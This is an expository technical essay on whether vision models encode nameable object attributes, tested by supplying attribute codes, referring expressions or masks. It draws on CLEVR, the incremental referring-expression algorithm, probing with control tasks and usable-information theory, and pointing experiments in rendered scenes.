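# Testing whether vision models encode human-nameable object attributes by supplying the attributes as codes, words or masks

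## Object attributes, referring expressions and the question being asked

A vision model is a neural network that turns an image into long lists of numbers, called features, which the rest of the system uses to classify, describe or locate what the image shows. People describe objects with words for colour, shape and size, but it isn't obvious that a model's features contain anything that corresponds to those words. One fairly direct test is to give a model the words, or an equivalent, along with the image and measure how much better it does than a model given only the image.

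*Learning to Refer* (Künkele and Dobnik, 2025) uses computer-rendered scenes to study how networks learn to describe objects to each other. One scene contains a large purple cylinder, a large purple sphere, two large cubes of other colours and a small turquoise sphere. Suppose one network has to mark where the cylinder is in the image, and a second network with the same design sees the same images but also receives the words "large purple cylinder". If the second network locates the cylinder more accurately, the words gave it something that the first network did not get from the pixels, but it is hard to say what.

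The object that a task is about is the target, and the other objects in the scene are distractors. An attribute is a property of an object, such as its colour, shape, size or material. It is human-nameable if its values have ordinary words, like "red" or "large". A network might distinguish objects well using only properties that nobody has a word for. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) studied networks that play a game in which they communicate about images. The networks succeeded, and their visual representations matched each other's almost perfectly but did not capture the conceptual properties of the objects in the pictures. A good score on a visual task alone is therefore weak evidence that a network's features encode colour or shape.

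### Ways to tell a network about an object

The simplest way to supply attributes is a one-hot code, a vector with one slot per attribute value, set to 1 for the value that holds and 0 elsewhere. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) follows the usual practice of making one such vector for each attribute and joining them end to end. Using the code requires no language ability, but the network must learn how each slot relates to the image.

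A referring expression does a similar job in words. *CLOSURE* (2019) defines it as a noun phrase that refers to an object or a set of objects. Here the term is used more narrowly for a phrase meant to single out the target from the distractors, such as "the small green cylinder".

A mask is a map of pixels that either marks the target's region or hides it. The dataset *CLEVR-Ref+* (2019) links phrases such as "The big blue sphere" to such regions. One of its scores is intersection over union, the area the predicted and true regions share divided by the area they cover together. A mask that marks the target doesn't name any attribute, but if it follows the object's outline, it reveals a good deal about shape.

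Supplied attributes act as a selecting cue when they identify the target object, as in the pointing example. They act as a supplementary label when something else, such as a box around the object, already identifies the target and the attributes only describe it further.

In many of these experiments, the picture first passes through a frozen encoder, a pretrained vision network whose weights the experimenters leave unchanged. Künkele and Dobnik used ResNet-101, a network for classifying photographs, and trained new layers on top of it. Because the encoder is frozen, the extra information can't affect the score by changing the encoder's features.

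The comparison also needs a pixel-only baseline, which is the same model trained on the same task without the attribute information. The gain is the score with that information minus the baseline's score. Künkele and Dobnik built their baseline by sending the pointing network random messages, which removes the messages' content but keeps the architecture the same.

### CLEVR, a world with known attributes

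These tests require the experimenter to know the true attributes of every object. *CLEVR*, a dataset of 100,000 synthetic images with about a million questions, makes that easy. Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) designed it to find out what visual question-answering systems can and can't do. The generator samples a scene graph, which lists objects with their attributes, positions and spatial relations, and then renders it as an image with the 3D program Blender. Each scene has three to ten objects, which never intersect and are all at least partly visible. The lights and camera shift slightly from image to image.

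Each picture is generated from a scene graph, so the attributes are exact and nobody has to annotate them. Johnson and colleagues pointed out that a scene graph could replace the vision component of a question-answering system and give it "perfect sight". Supplying only the target's attributes gives a model part of that information.

Objects in CLEVR come in three shapes (cube, sphere, cylinder), two sizes, two materials and eight colours. Leave material out, as Künkele and Dobnik do in their list of controlled attributes, and there are 3 × 2 × 8 = 48 combinations. A one-hot code needs only 3 + 2 + 8 = 13 slots to state any of them. With the slots in the order cube, cylinder, sphere; small, large; blue, brown, cyan, gray, green, purple, red, yellow, the large purple cylinder is

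0 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0.

(The small sphere's turquoise is called "cyan" in CLEVR.) A single vector with one slot for each of the 48 combinations would identify the combination just as well, but it would not show that a purple cylinder and a purple sphere share a colour. Adding material would increase the slots from 13 to 15 and the combinations from 48 to 96.

Random sampling in CLEVR also mostly prevents a model from guessing an object's colour from what the object is, as it could guess "yellow" for a banana in a photograph. Johnson and colleagues tested a network that received the questions but not the images, and it scored close to chance on attributes: about 50% for size, 12.5% for colour, 50% for material and 33.3% for shape.

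They also deliberately put a shortcut back into one version of the data, in which cubes came only in gray, blue, brown or yellow and cylinders only in the other four colours. They trained on that version and then swapped the palettes for the test. Their strongest model fell from 85% to 51% on questions about the colour of cubes and cylinders, so it had been getting some of its colour answers from shape. A model can report colour correctly without having anything like a separate representation of it.

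CLEVR's "large" and "small" are absolute sizes in the 3D world, so a large object at the back of the scene may cover fewer pixels than a small one at the front. In everyday speech, "large" usually means large compared with the objects around it.

### The incremental algorithm

A one-hot code can list every attribute of an object, but a referring expression requires choosing which ones to mention. The standard procedure for choosing them comes from Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, published in *Cognitive Science* in 1995. They represent an object as a set of attribute–value pairs, such as ⟨colour, purple⟩. Let *r* be the target and *C* the set of distractors. A set of pairs *L* is a distinguishing description if every pair in *L* is true of *r*, and if for every member of *C* at least one pair in *L*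 is false of it.

Their incremental algorithm builds *L* like this:

1. Start with an empty *L*, all the distractors in *C*, and a fixed order of preference over the attributes.
2. Take the next attribute in the order and look up the target's value for it.
3. Find the distractors still in *C* that lack this value. If there are any, add the pair to *L* and remove those distractors from *C*. If there are none, skip the attribute.
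4. Stop when *C* is empty, and add a head noun if *L* doesn't contain one yet. If the attributes run out while distractors remain, report failure.

(The full version also chooses between general and specific values, "dog" or "chihuahua", and checks that the hearer can perceive the difference. CLEVR's attributes have no such levels.)

In the scene from the beginning, with the order shape, colour, size, the algorithm tries shape first. The target is a cylinder and the four distractors are two spheres and two cubes, so "cylinder" rules out all four and the algorithm stops with "the cylinder". If the scene also contains a small purple cylinder, shape rules out the same four objects but not the new one. Colour is next, but the remaining distractor is purple too, so "purple" rules out nothing and the algorithm skips it. Size separates the two cylinders, and the result is "the large cylinder".

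With another order the same scenes give different phrases:

| Order of preference | Original scene | With a small purple cylinder added |
|---|---|---|
| shape, colour, size | the cylinder | the large cylinder |
| colour, shape, size | the purple cylinder | the large purple cylinder |
| size, colour, shape | the large purple cylinder | the large purple cylinder |

The longer phrases contain words the hearer doesn't need. In the original scene, under the colour-first order, "purple" removes the cubes and the turquoise sphere, and then "cylinder" removes the purple sphere. "Cylinder" alone would have removed all four, but the algorithm never goes back to delete a word. It therefore doesn't guarantee the shortest description, although Künkele and Dobnik describe it as identifying the object with the lowest number of words. Dale and Reiter gave up that guarantee deliberately, because finding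 the shortest description is NP-hard (no known method stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows) and people don't seem to do it anyway. Shown a white bird, a black cup and a white cup, people tend to say "the white bird" where "the bird" would do. In a later paper, *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, Dale and Reiter describe the algorithm as efficient, though its descriptions contain some redundancy.

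The phrase matters in an experiment on attributes because it determines what information the network receives. "The cylinder" doesn't specify colour or size, so neither can explain any gain from the phrase. It does imply that none of the distractors is a cylinder, which the network can use if it has learned how these phrases work. The 13-slot code for the target always specifies all three attributes but gives no information about the distractors, since it is the same whatever else is in the scene.

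The mix of scenes also affects what a dataset tests. Sadler and Schlangen (2023), in *Pento-DIARef*, ran the algorithm on boards of coloured puzzle pieces with colour first in the order. When they filled the boards at random, colour alone identified the target in around 84,000 of 148,000 training examples. A dataset like that largely tests colour. They also built a second one with a more even spread of phrases. Such expressions are still written by contrasting the target with the other objects. For example, the instructions for attribute phrases in the benchmark *RefBench-PRO* (2025) require comparing the target with every other object to find what is true of it alone.

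### Present, readable, used

"Does the model represent colour?" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

Saying that a vision model encodes colour can mean that its features differ systematically with the colour of the object. This is a weak condition, because raw pixels meet it, and so would the output of any encoder that scrambled the pixels without losing any.

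Saying that a vision model encodes colour can mean that colour is readable, so a simple reader can extract it from the model's internal features. The usual reader is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from those features. What is readable depends on the reader, because a large network may recover what a linear one can't. Usable information is the term for the information about a quantity that a given class of predictors can extract from an input.

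Or it can mean that the model uses colour, so that its own output depends on it.

CLIP, a 2021 model that learned to match images with captions, can encode which colour belongs to which object and still often fail to pick the caption that pairs them correctly. In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) took CLEVR scenes with two objects and trained a linear probe for each kind of object. The probes predicted attributes such as the cube's colour from CLIP's embedding of the image (one list of numbers for the whole picture). On pairings of colour and object that were not in the training data, they were right 96% of the time, compared with 12% for guessing. But when CLIP had to choose between the correct caption, such as "red cube and blue sphere", and one with the colours swapped, "blue cube and red sphere", it was right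 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Swapped captions test binding, meaning whether a model represents which attribute belongs to which object, and not just which attributes occur in the image. The probes also test binding, but less cleanly than it appears from comparing 96% with 12%. As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to represent the attributes in an image without tying them to objects, and probes on those image embeddings still reached 66%, since knowing the two colours in the scene already narrows the guess to one in two. CLIP's 96% is well above the control's 66%, so the binding is readable from its image embeddings, but its caption matching hardly uses it. Applying a linear transformation to the text embeddings, without changing either encoder, improved the matching, which would be hard to explain if the information had been missing.

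Something similar may happen in vision-language models, which feed image features to a language model that writes the answer. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research suggesting that some of these models' perceptual failures arise in the language decoder even when the image encoder's features are adequate. A model's use of attribute information can also vary with the task. The 2016 systems that Johnson and colleagues tested could often name an object's attribute, but they all scored about 50% on yes-or-no questions about whether two objects had the same size or colour.

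A more direct test of whether a model uses an attribute is to change the attribute in the image and see whether the answer changes too. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) does this with classic visual illusions, altering each picture so that the correct answer reverses. Many of the models it covers kept their old answer, which is good evidence that the altered property did not drive the answer but doesn't explain why. The possible causes listed in the paper range from tangled visual features to a language model that defaults to familiar answers.

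Supplying attributes is a different kind of intervention because it leaves the image unchanged and adds a second source of information. In the pointing example, a network that uses "large purple cylinder" to find the target must have connected at least one of those words with something in its features, and in that scene "cylinder" alone would be enough. The other network's lower score is harder to interpret. The colours, shapes and sizes of all five objects may have been readable from its features, and it could still have pointed to the wrong object because its input didn't specify the target.

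## What a gain from supplied attributes does and does not imply

In the pointing example, only the phrase identified the target. Suppose instead that both networks receive an image with a box around the large purple cylinder and have to estimate how far away it is. The box now identifies the target for both, and "large purple cylinder" only repeats what is visible inside it. The phrase could still help, but the gain would come from the word "large", because apparent size is a poor guide to distance without the real size.

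Some notation makes the difference precise. Let X be everything the baseline receives (the image, and the box if there is one), A the target's attributes and Y the correct answer. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains for an observer who has X and unlimited computing power. The conditional mutual information

I(Y;A|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,A)

is the part of that uncertainty that A removes. For a selecting cue it is positive. For a supplementary label it is zero, or close to it.

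### A guess between two objects

Take a scene with two objects, either of which is equally likely to be the target. Without a cue, even a perfect observer of the image is right only half the time and lacks log₂ 2 = 1 bit. (With five objects it would lack log₂ 5, about 2.3 bits.) Now give a guesser the target's attributes, and suppose that it becomes right 95% of the time, puts 95% on its choice every time and errs equally often in both directions. The uncertainty that remains is

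−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 ≈ 0.29 bits,

so the cue delivered about 0.71 of the missing bit.

The assumption about confidence matters more than it might seem. A guesser that is certain and right in 90% of scenes, and tosses a coin in the other 10%, also scores 95%, but it lacks only 0.1 bits. A guesser that puts 99.9% on its choice every time, and is wrong in 5% of scenes, has an average loss of about 0.5 bits because each confident error costs so much. All three have the same accuracy, so a gain in percentage points doesn't translate into bits unless the experimenter also records the probabilities. (Some experiments in rendered scenes score the probability mass that a network puts on the target's region, which is closer to what the formula needs.)

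A selecting cue should therefore improve the score of any model that can match A to pixels, and the size of the gain depends heavily on how hard the task was without the cue. The high score with the cue is the evidence about the features. To locate an object from the cue "purple", a network needs features that differ between the purple object and the distractors, and those differences must be tied to places in the image, which is a form of binding.

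That evidence covers only the contrasts in the scenes. If the distractors are always red or yellow, a network can succeed when given "purple" without distinguishing purple from blue.

The cue also limits the accuracy a network can reach. If the two objects draw their colours independently and uniformly from CLEVR's eight, the colours match in one scene in eight. A cue that gives only colour can't distinguish the objects in those scenes, so the network has to guess, and its highest expected accuracy is 7/8 + 1/16, or 93.75%. A network that scored 93% would therefore be identifying colour almost perfectly, and most of its error would come from the ambiguous cue rather than from its features.

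### Labels that repeat the picture

The same quantity can also be written as I(Y;A|X) = H(A|X) − H(A|X,Y). When a box already marks the target and the image shows its attributes, X determines A, so both terms are zero and A adds no information about any answer. An observer with unlimited computing power would therefore gain nothing from the label.

In real images, the label may contain information that the pixels don't, for example when another object hides half the target or the light is poor. Part of a gain could then come from that extra information. CLEVR mostly avoids this problem because all its objects are at least partly visible, but photographs often don't.

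Gains from such labels can still be large. In the game *GuessWhat?!*, one player picks an object in a photograph, another asks yes-or-no questions about it, and a guesser then chooses from a list of candidate objects. Many guessers receive the category of every candidate, such as "dog" or "chair". (A category is broader than an attribute in the sense used here, but it works the same way as a label.) The categories don't reveal which candidate is the target. *Imagining Grounded Conceptual Representations from Perceptual Information in Situated Guessing Games* (2020) compares several guessers with and without them, on dialogues in which human players had succeeded:

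| Guesser | With category labels | Without | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDSE-SL | 62.96% | 46.01% | 16.95 |
| LSTM+Image | 60.50% | 48.60% | 11.90 |
| ParallelAttention | 63.40% | 59.70% | 3.70 |

Random choice scores 17.10% and people score 90.80%. The gain ranges from under 4 points to 17, although the labels and the game are the same in each row, so it can't depend on the photographs alone. The table doesn't isolate a cause, because the networks differ in several ways.

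Two further versions of GDSE-SL suggest where its 17-point gain came from. One used categories predicted from the image instead of the true ones and reached 51.00%. The other used features that it learned to derive from perceptual information and reached 58.90%, recovering about three quarters of the gain. Most of what the labels contributed was therefore available in the image, but the plain version hadn't extracted it.

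### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, explain how a label can add no information in Shannon's sense and still help. They use the example of an encrypted message. A reader with unlimited computation could decrypt it, so the encrypted text and the plain text have the same mutual information with anything the reader might want to predict. But the plain text is far more useful to a real reader, whose computation is limited.

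They replace the all-powerful observer with a predictive family V, the set of predictors that somebody is actually able to use, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f takes an input x and returns a probability for every possible answer. The uncertainty that remains for the family is the loss of its best member,

Hᵥ(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log₂ f[x](y) over all f in V,

and the usable information is the amount by which the input lowers it,

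Iᵥ(X→Y) = Hᵥ(Y|∅) − Hᵥ(Y|X),

where ∅ stands for having no input. If V contains every function, these become Shannon's quantities. The theory needs one technical condition, "optional ignorance", which means that the family always includes a predictor that ignores the input. Given that, usable information is never negative, and it is zero when X and Y are independent.

Processing can't increase Shannon information (the data processing inequality), but it can increase usable information, which is the reason to have a vision encoder. Xu and colleagues point out that no function of the pixels has more mutual information with an image's label than the pixels do, yet good features make the label much easier to predict. Conversely, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a highly nonlinear encoding may hold a lot of total information but little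 that is usable.

The gain from supplied attributes corresponds to a conditional version that Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Conditional probing*. They used it to measure what a deep layer of a language model adds to plain word embeddings. With the image as the starting point and the attributes as the addition, it becomes

Iᵥ(A→Y|X) = Hᵥ(Y|X) − Hᵥ(Y|X,A).

This gain can be positive even when I(Y;A|X) is zero. Suppose a frozen encoder outputs two features for the boxed object, u and v, each either +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally common. The object is a cube when u and v are equal and a cylinder when they differ, and the task is to identify the shape. The features determine the shape, so H(Y|X) = 0. But a linear classifier can only add weighted values of u and v, and under this loss it does best by assigning 50% to each shape every time, so Hᵥ(Y|X) = 1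 bit. If the shape is supplied as a label, the classifier can copy it, and the loss falls to zero. The gain is 1 bit, even though the label adds no information about the shape beyond what the features contain. A classifier that can multiply u by v gains nothing from the label.

A gain from a supplementary label means that this reader, trained this way, didn't extract the attribute A well enough from X for the task. The encoder may have discarded the attribute, or kept it in a form the reader couldn't use, and the gain alone can't show which. Training a larger reader on the same frozen features can help distinguish the two. If its baseline matches the score obtained with the label, the attribute was in the features. If it doesn't, the attribute may be missing, or the larger reader may still be too small or have too little training data.

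A gain from supplied attributes doesn't even show that simple classifiers can't read those attributes from the model's features. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) covers networks that classify photographs mostly by texture. Linear classifiers trained on a frozen layer of one of them, AlexNet, identified an object's shape 77.9% of the time and its texture 65.6% of the time. For ResNet-50, the figures were 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture, so shape was still quite readable. Supplying a shape label might well improve such a network's decisions, because its output underuses the shape information in its features.

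These quantities are fairly easy to measure. In *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021) train one model with the input and one with an empty input, then compare their average log loss on held-out examples. For a supplied attribute A, the comparison is between a model trained with A and one trained without it.

The estimate of usable information is sensitive to overfitting. On a dataset of sentence pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues found that after ten rounds of training it fell to its lowest point for all four of their models, while accuracy barely declined. The probability the models assigned to correct answers dropped long before the answers themselves changed. The value for a single example can also be negative, when the input makes the right answer look less likely. The theory guarantees only that the true total isn't negative,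 and with limited data even the measured total can fall below zero.

It also matters that the model gets the attributes together with the image. Comparing a model that has only the attributes with one that has only the image doesn't measure what the attributes add to the image, because each might contain something the other lacks. Hewitt and colleagues compared the two methods on ELMo, a 2018 language model. When they subtracted the score of the word embeddings from the score of ELMo's second layer, the layer seemed to add 0.16 bits of information about parts of speech. When they gave the probe both at once, the layer added 0.20 bits.

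### When the score doesn't move

A missing gain is harder to interpret than a gain. If a supplementary label doesn't help, the optimistic explanation is that the model had already extracted the attribute, which is plausible for some current systems. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether a CLEVR picture contained an object such as a gray rubber cube, and trained linear probes on the models' hidden states. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the probes recovered the object's colour with 85% accuracy, compared with 12% for guessing. The question sometimes mentioned the colour, which would help the probe, but they report that the hidden states also retained attributes that the question left out. A colour label might add very little for a model like that.

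But the attribute may also be irrelevant to the task. A colour label won't help a model count objects, even if its encoder turns every image gray.

A supplied code may also fail to raise the score because the network doesn't learn to use it. A 13-slot code joined to a few thousand image features is a small part of the input, and a short training run may leave the weights on the code close to where they started. One way to check is to train the same network to copy the code to its output. If it can't, the lack of improvement on the real task is no evidence about the encoder.

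The score may also be at its ceiling. A baseline at 99% can gain at most one point, which ordinary variation between training runs can hide. This can happen with selecting cues too, if the scenes already show which object is the target. For example, when the target is always the object nearest the centre, a pixel-only network can find it without a cue.

Fedzechkina and colleagues show that a probe may not settle whether a model encodes an attribute, because the result can depend on which part of the model the probe reads. The colour was available inside their model, but a probe recovered it only 14% of the time, barely better than guessing, from the two output values that mostly decide between "Yes" and "No".

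### Any consistent code can work

A network can learn nearly any code, provided that the code is consistent and the features distinguish the objects. So if a network reliably finds purple things when given "purple" as a selecting cue, this does not show that it organises objects by colour as people do.

The slots in a one-hot code have no meaning until the network learns one, so swapping the slots for "purple" and "red" throughout training and testing changes nothing. Swapping words can make a difference if the part of the network that reads them has already learned English. A stronger test is to change how the colours are grouped. There are 35 ways to divide CLEVR's eight colours into two groups of four, and English has no word for most of them. Johnson and colleagues used one of these divisions in their palette experiment, and a code could mark it as easily as it marks "purple".

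Even a simple classifier may learn all 35 groupings of the colours. If the average feature vectors for the eight colours lie in general position in a space of seven or more dimensions, a linear classifier can separate them into any two groups. Encoders usually have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Individual objects scatter around these averages, so the separation won't be perfect, but success with an arbitrary grouping shouldn't be surprising. Bouchacourt and Baroni's networks similarly succeeded without human categories.

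Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this problem. They studied probes that predict parts of speech from ELMo's representations. For comparison, they built a control task by assigning each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it keeps wherever it occurs. The control labels are as consistent as the real ones but have no linguistic content, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

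A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the more flexible one could have scored almost as well on meaningless labels. When Hewitt and Liang cut its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, the probe still scored 97.2% on the real task, but its control score fell to 80.6%.

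Features may encode a property even when a probe for it has low selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats low selectivity as leaving the question open. The measure itself has also been questioned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a prompting-based method that reached 74.48% on randomly assigned parts of speech. By that measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, but other tests in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that random labels can still be recoverable from the representation. If the features identify the word, they contain what is needed to look up its random label, so the accuracy is not due to the probe alone.

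That objection is even stronger in CLEVR. An English corpus has thousands of different words to memorise, while colour, shape and size give only 48 kinds of object. If an encoder separates all 48, a reader can learn almost any labelling of them. A high score on the control would then reflect how finely the features distinguish objects, and would be little evidence of whether the reader is too powerful.

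A network could show a preference for human categories by learning them from fewer examples than arbitrary ones. If it learns "purple" from 100 examples but needs 10,000 for an arbitrary set of colours and shapes, its features suit the human category better. Similarly, Hewitt and Liang found that their parts-of-speech probes became more selective when trained on fewer sentences, which suggests that the real task takes fewer examples to learn than one with random labels.

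### Controls and what they rule out

Most of the rival explanations for a gain have a control that would expose them.

| Control | What changes | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled codes | Each image comes with another target's code | Extra input helps whatever it contains |
| Attributes without the image | The model gets the code and no picture | The answer follows from the attributes alone |
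| Arbitrary groupings | The code marks random sets of values, fixed throughout | The network can learn any consistent code equally well |
| Untrained encoder | Random weights replace the pretrained ones | Pretraining contributed nothing |
| Matched capacity | The baseline gets a constant vector as long as the code | The larger network had more weights |
| One attribute withheld | The code omits colour, then shape, then size | A different attribute produced the gain |
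| Held-out combinations | The test includes, say, purple cylinders that training left out | The network memorised whole combinations |

Shuffling the codes during training makes them uninformative, so any gain that remains does not come from the attributes. Shuffling them at test time checks whether a network trained on correct codes follows them. In the two-object scene, for example, one can give the network the distractor's code. If the network relies on the code, it should choose the distractor, and its accuracy should fall from 95% to about 5%.

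A cruder shuffle can also remove too much. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when patched in elsewhere. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the true labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat this control by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The equivalent for objects would be to shuffle colour codes separately among cubes and among cylinders. If colour and shape are correlated in the data, as in Johnson and colleagues' palettes, this keeps whatever the colour code reveals about shape and removes its other information.

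Testing without the image matters most for supplementary labels, because an attribute can contain the answer. (Concept bottleneck models use this deliberately, predicting attributes from the image and then the answer from the attributes alone.) *CompGuessWhat?!* (Suglia, Konstas and colleagues, 2020) used a version of this control on models that play the guessing game. It trained linear classifiers to predict the target's attributes from a model's internal state at the end of a dialogue. For attributes specific to the picture, such as colour, size and position, the classifiers had an F1 score of 47.6 out of 100 using the state that combined dialogue and image, and 45.3 using the dialogue part alone (F1 balances missed attributes against false ones). For general attributes of the kind of object, the scores were 59.9 and 57.0. Nearly all the attribute information that the classifiers found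 therefore came from the dialogue.

Image features alone gave 31.7 and 24.5 on the same two sets. These scores do not measure how well the image encoder represents attributes, because the features described the whole scene and the classifier, like a pointing network without a phrase, was given nothing to identify the target.

An untrained encoder is a strong baseline because random filters preserve much of the information in the pixels. *What shapes feature representations?* (2020) reports that colour was perfectly decodable from the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet with random weights, and from an untrained ResNet-50. On another set of images, shape and texture could each be decoded from the untrained AlexNet with more than 60% accuracy, where chance is 4.3%. If a colour cue helps as much with an untrained encoder as with a pretrained one, the gain is not evidence that pretraining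 taught the network anything about colour, even though colour can be decoded from its features.

Representations with nearly equal probing accuracy can still differ in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's second layer with an untrained network that took the same word embeddings as input. Linear probes predicted parts of speech with 96.6% accuracy from the trained layer and 96.3% from the untrained network, but their selectivity was 31.4 and 20.6 respectively. They suggest that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

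To match capacity, Hewitt and colleagues replace the missing input with zeros, so that both probes have the same shape. Künkele and Dobnik's random messages serve a similar purpose, but a message that changes from image to image is noise that the baseline must learn to ignore. With little data it may fail to, which would exaggerate the gain. A constant input avoids this small drawback. The code should also enter through trainable weights. Hewitt and colleagues point out that if a frozen random layer mixes two inputs, the network can't ignore one of them, so extra information is no longer guaranteed to be harmless.

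Withholding one attribute at a time seems like the obvious way to find out which one matters, but the scenes limit what it can reveal. Take the two-object game again, with both objects drawing colour, shape and size independently and uniformly. A perfect guesser with the full code scores 99.0%, because one pair in 48 is identical. With parts of the code, the best possible scores are these:

| Attribute | Supplied alone | Withheld, with the other two supplied |
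|---|---|---|
| Colour | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| Shape | 83.3% | 96.9% |
| Size | 75.0% | 97.9% |

Removing size lowers a perfect guesser's score by only about one point, because colour and shape nearly always identify the target without it. From this drop, an experimenter might conclude that the network hardly represents size, even though it represents size perfectly. Supplying each attribute alone is a fairer test, and the clearest test uses scenes in which the two objects differ only in size. Ethayarajh and colleagues isolate parts of text inputs in much the same way. In a hate speech detection dataset, they found that 50 potentially offensive words accounted for most of the information that the language model BERT could use.

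Held-out combinations test whether a network has learned "purple" and "cylinder" separately. The 13-slot code suits this test because training includes purple objects of other shapes and cylinders of other colours, so both slots are used. With a code that had one slot for each of the 48 combinations, the network would be bound to fail, because the slot for purple cylinders would never have been active in training. A similar problem may have affected the guessing game, where the best player that Suglia and colleagues tested picked the right object 59.8% of the time in ordinary games and 29.8% in pictures containing only unfamiliar categories. They attribute the drop to the guessers' dependence on category embeddings, which don't exist for categories missing from training. The image features may have been enough to distinguish a crocodile, for example, even though the guesser had no code for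 it.

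## Experiments that describe the target to a model in rendered scenes

The pointing example comes from an experiment by Künkele and Dobnik, who mainly wanted to know whether two networks can invent a language for describing objects to each other. They used English phrases to test each network separately. The phrases are cues for selecting the target, so most of the evidence about the network's features is how well it points when given the phrase.

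### The scenes and the score

Künkele and Dobnik modified CLEVR's generator to control how the distractors resemble the target, and rendered three datasets of 10,000 images each. The target appears with one distractor in Dale-2 and with four in Dale-5. In both, a distractor shares at most two of the target's three attributes (shape, colour and size), so the target is always unique, but distractors may be identical to each other. In the third dataset, CLEVR color, the target appears with six to nine distractors that differ from it only in colour.

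The network that points is the receiver. It works in four steps:

1. A frozen ResNet-101 turns the image into features, and two small trainable layers condense these into a grid of 14 × 14 regions with 128 numbers each.
2. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, turns the message into a vector.
3. The receiver takes the dot product of the message vector with each region's vector.
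4. A softmax turns the 196 products into probabilities that add up to 1.

The correct answer is a block of 3 × 3 regions around the target's centre. The score, which Künkele and Dobnik call the probability mass, is the share of the probability that falls inside this block. A receiver that spread its probability evenly over the image would score 9/196, or about 4.6%. A more useful comparison is a receiver that finds every object but cannot distinguish the target, and so divides its probability evenly among the objects. It would score about 50% on Dale-2, 20% on Dale-5 and between 10% and 14% on CLEVR color.

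The dot product makes the receiver closely similar to a linear probe. The message only sets the weights the receiver uses to sum the numbers in each region's vector, and can't change the vectors themselves. So the word "brown" can pick out a brown cylinder only if the vectors already differ by colour in a way that shows up in a weighted sum.

### Pointing with and without a phrase

For the pixel-only baseline, the receiver gets random messages. In the language game, a second network, the sender, gets a crop of every object, with the target's crop first, and composes a message from symbols with no initial meaning. Both networks learn from how well the receiver points to the target across 128,000 games. In the last condition, the receiver gets phrases that the incremental algorithm generates, such as "brown cylinder", instead of messages from a sender.

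| Message to the receiver | Dale-2 | Dale-5 | CLEVR color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (baseline) | 62.16% | 49.61% | 41.68% |
| Invented, best configuration | 96.24% | 84.03% | 67.88% |
| Referring expression | 95.16% | 92.19% | 95.33% |
| Gain from the referring expression, in points | 33.00 | 42.58 | 53.65 |

The CLEVR color result is the easiest to interpret. All the objects in a scene have the same shape and size, so only "brown" in "brown cylinder" helps identify the target, and with it the receiver assigns 95% of its probability to the correct object out of seven to ten. The region vectors must therefore separate the colours and tie each colour to a place in the image. This is good evidence that a fairly simple model can extract colour, bound to objects, from ResNet-101's features. Künkele and Dobnik report no run with an untrained encoder, however, so the result isn't evidence that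 ResNet-101 learned about colour from photographs.

The conditions differ in more than the message. The receiver that read phrases had a hidden state of 1,500 numbers, while the one in the language game had 500. It trained for 20 passes through the data, which would be 160,000 examples if 8,000 of the 10,000 images were for training. The figures for invented messages are also the best of 20 combinations of message length and vocabulary size. These differences don't undermine the 54-point gain on CLEVR color, because even a larger network can't tell from the picture alone which object is the target. I would be more cautious about the 8-point difference between phrases and invented messages on Dale-5.

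 The difference could come partly from the larger network and the longer training.

Künkele and Dobnik also don't report a run with shuffled phrases, so some of the 95% on Dale-2 may come from whatever lets the baseline reach 62%.

### Whether size is the hardest attribute

Künkele and Dobnik also trained the sender, without a receiver, to write the algorithm's phrases. The sender encodes a crop of each object with ResNet-101, reduces each encoding to 100 numbers, and combines these into 500 numbers. An LSTM uses those to fill three slots, for size, colour and shape, and should leave a slot blank when the algorithm doesn't mention that attribute. After 30 passes through the data, the sender wrote exactly the right phrase for 99% of Dale-2 scenes, 93% of CLEVR color scenes and 69% of Dale-5 scenes.

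On Dale-5 the three attributes came out very differently. Precision is the share of the words produced that were correct, and recall is the share of the required words that the sender produced:

| Dale-5 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Colour | 92.4% | 93.0% |
| Size | 69.4% | 64.1% |

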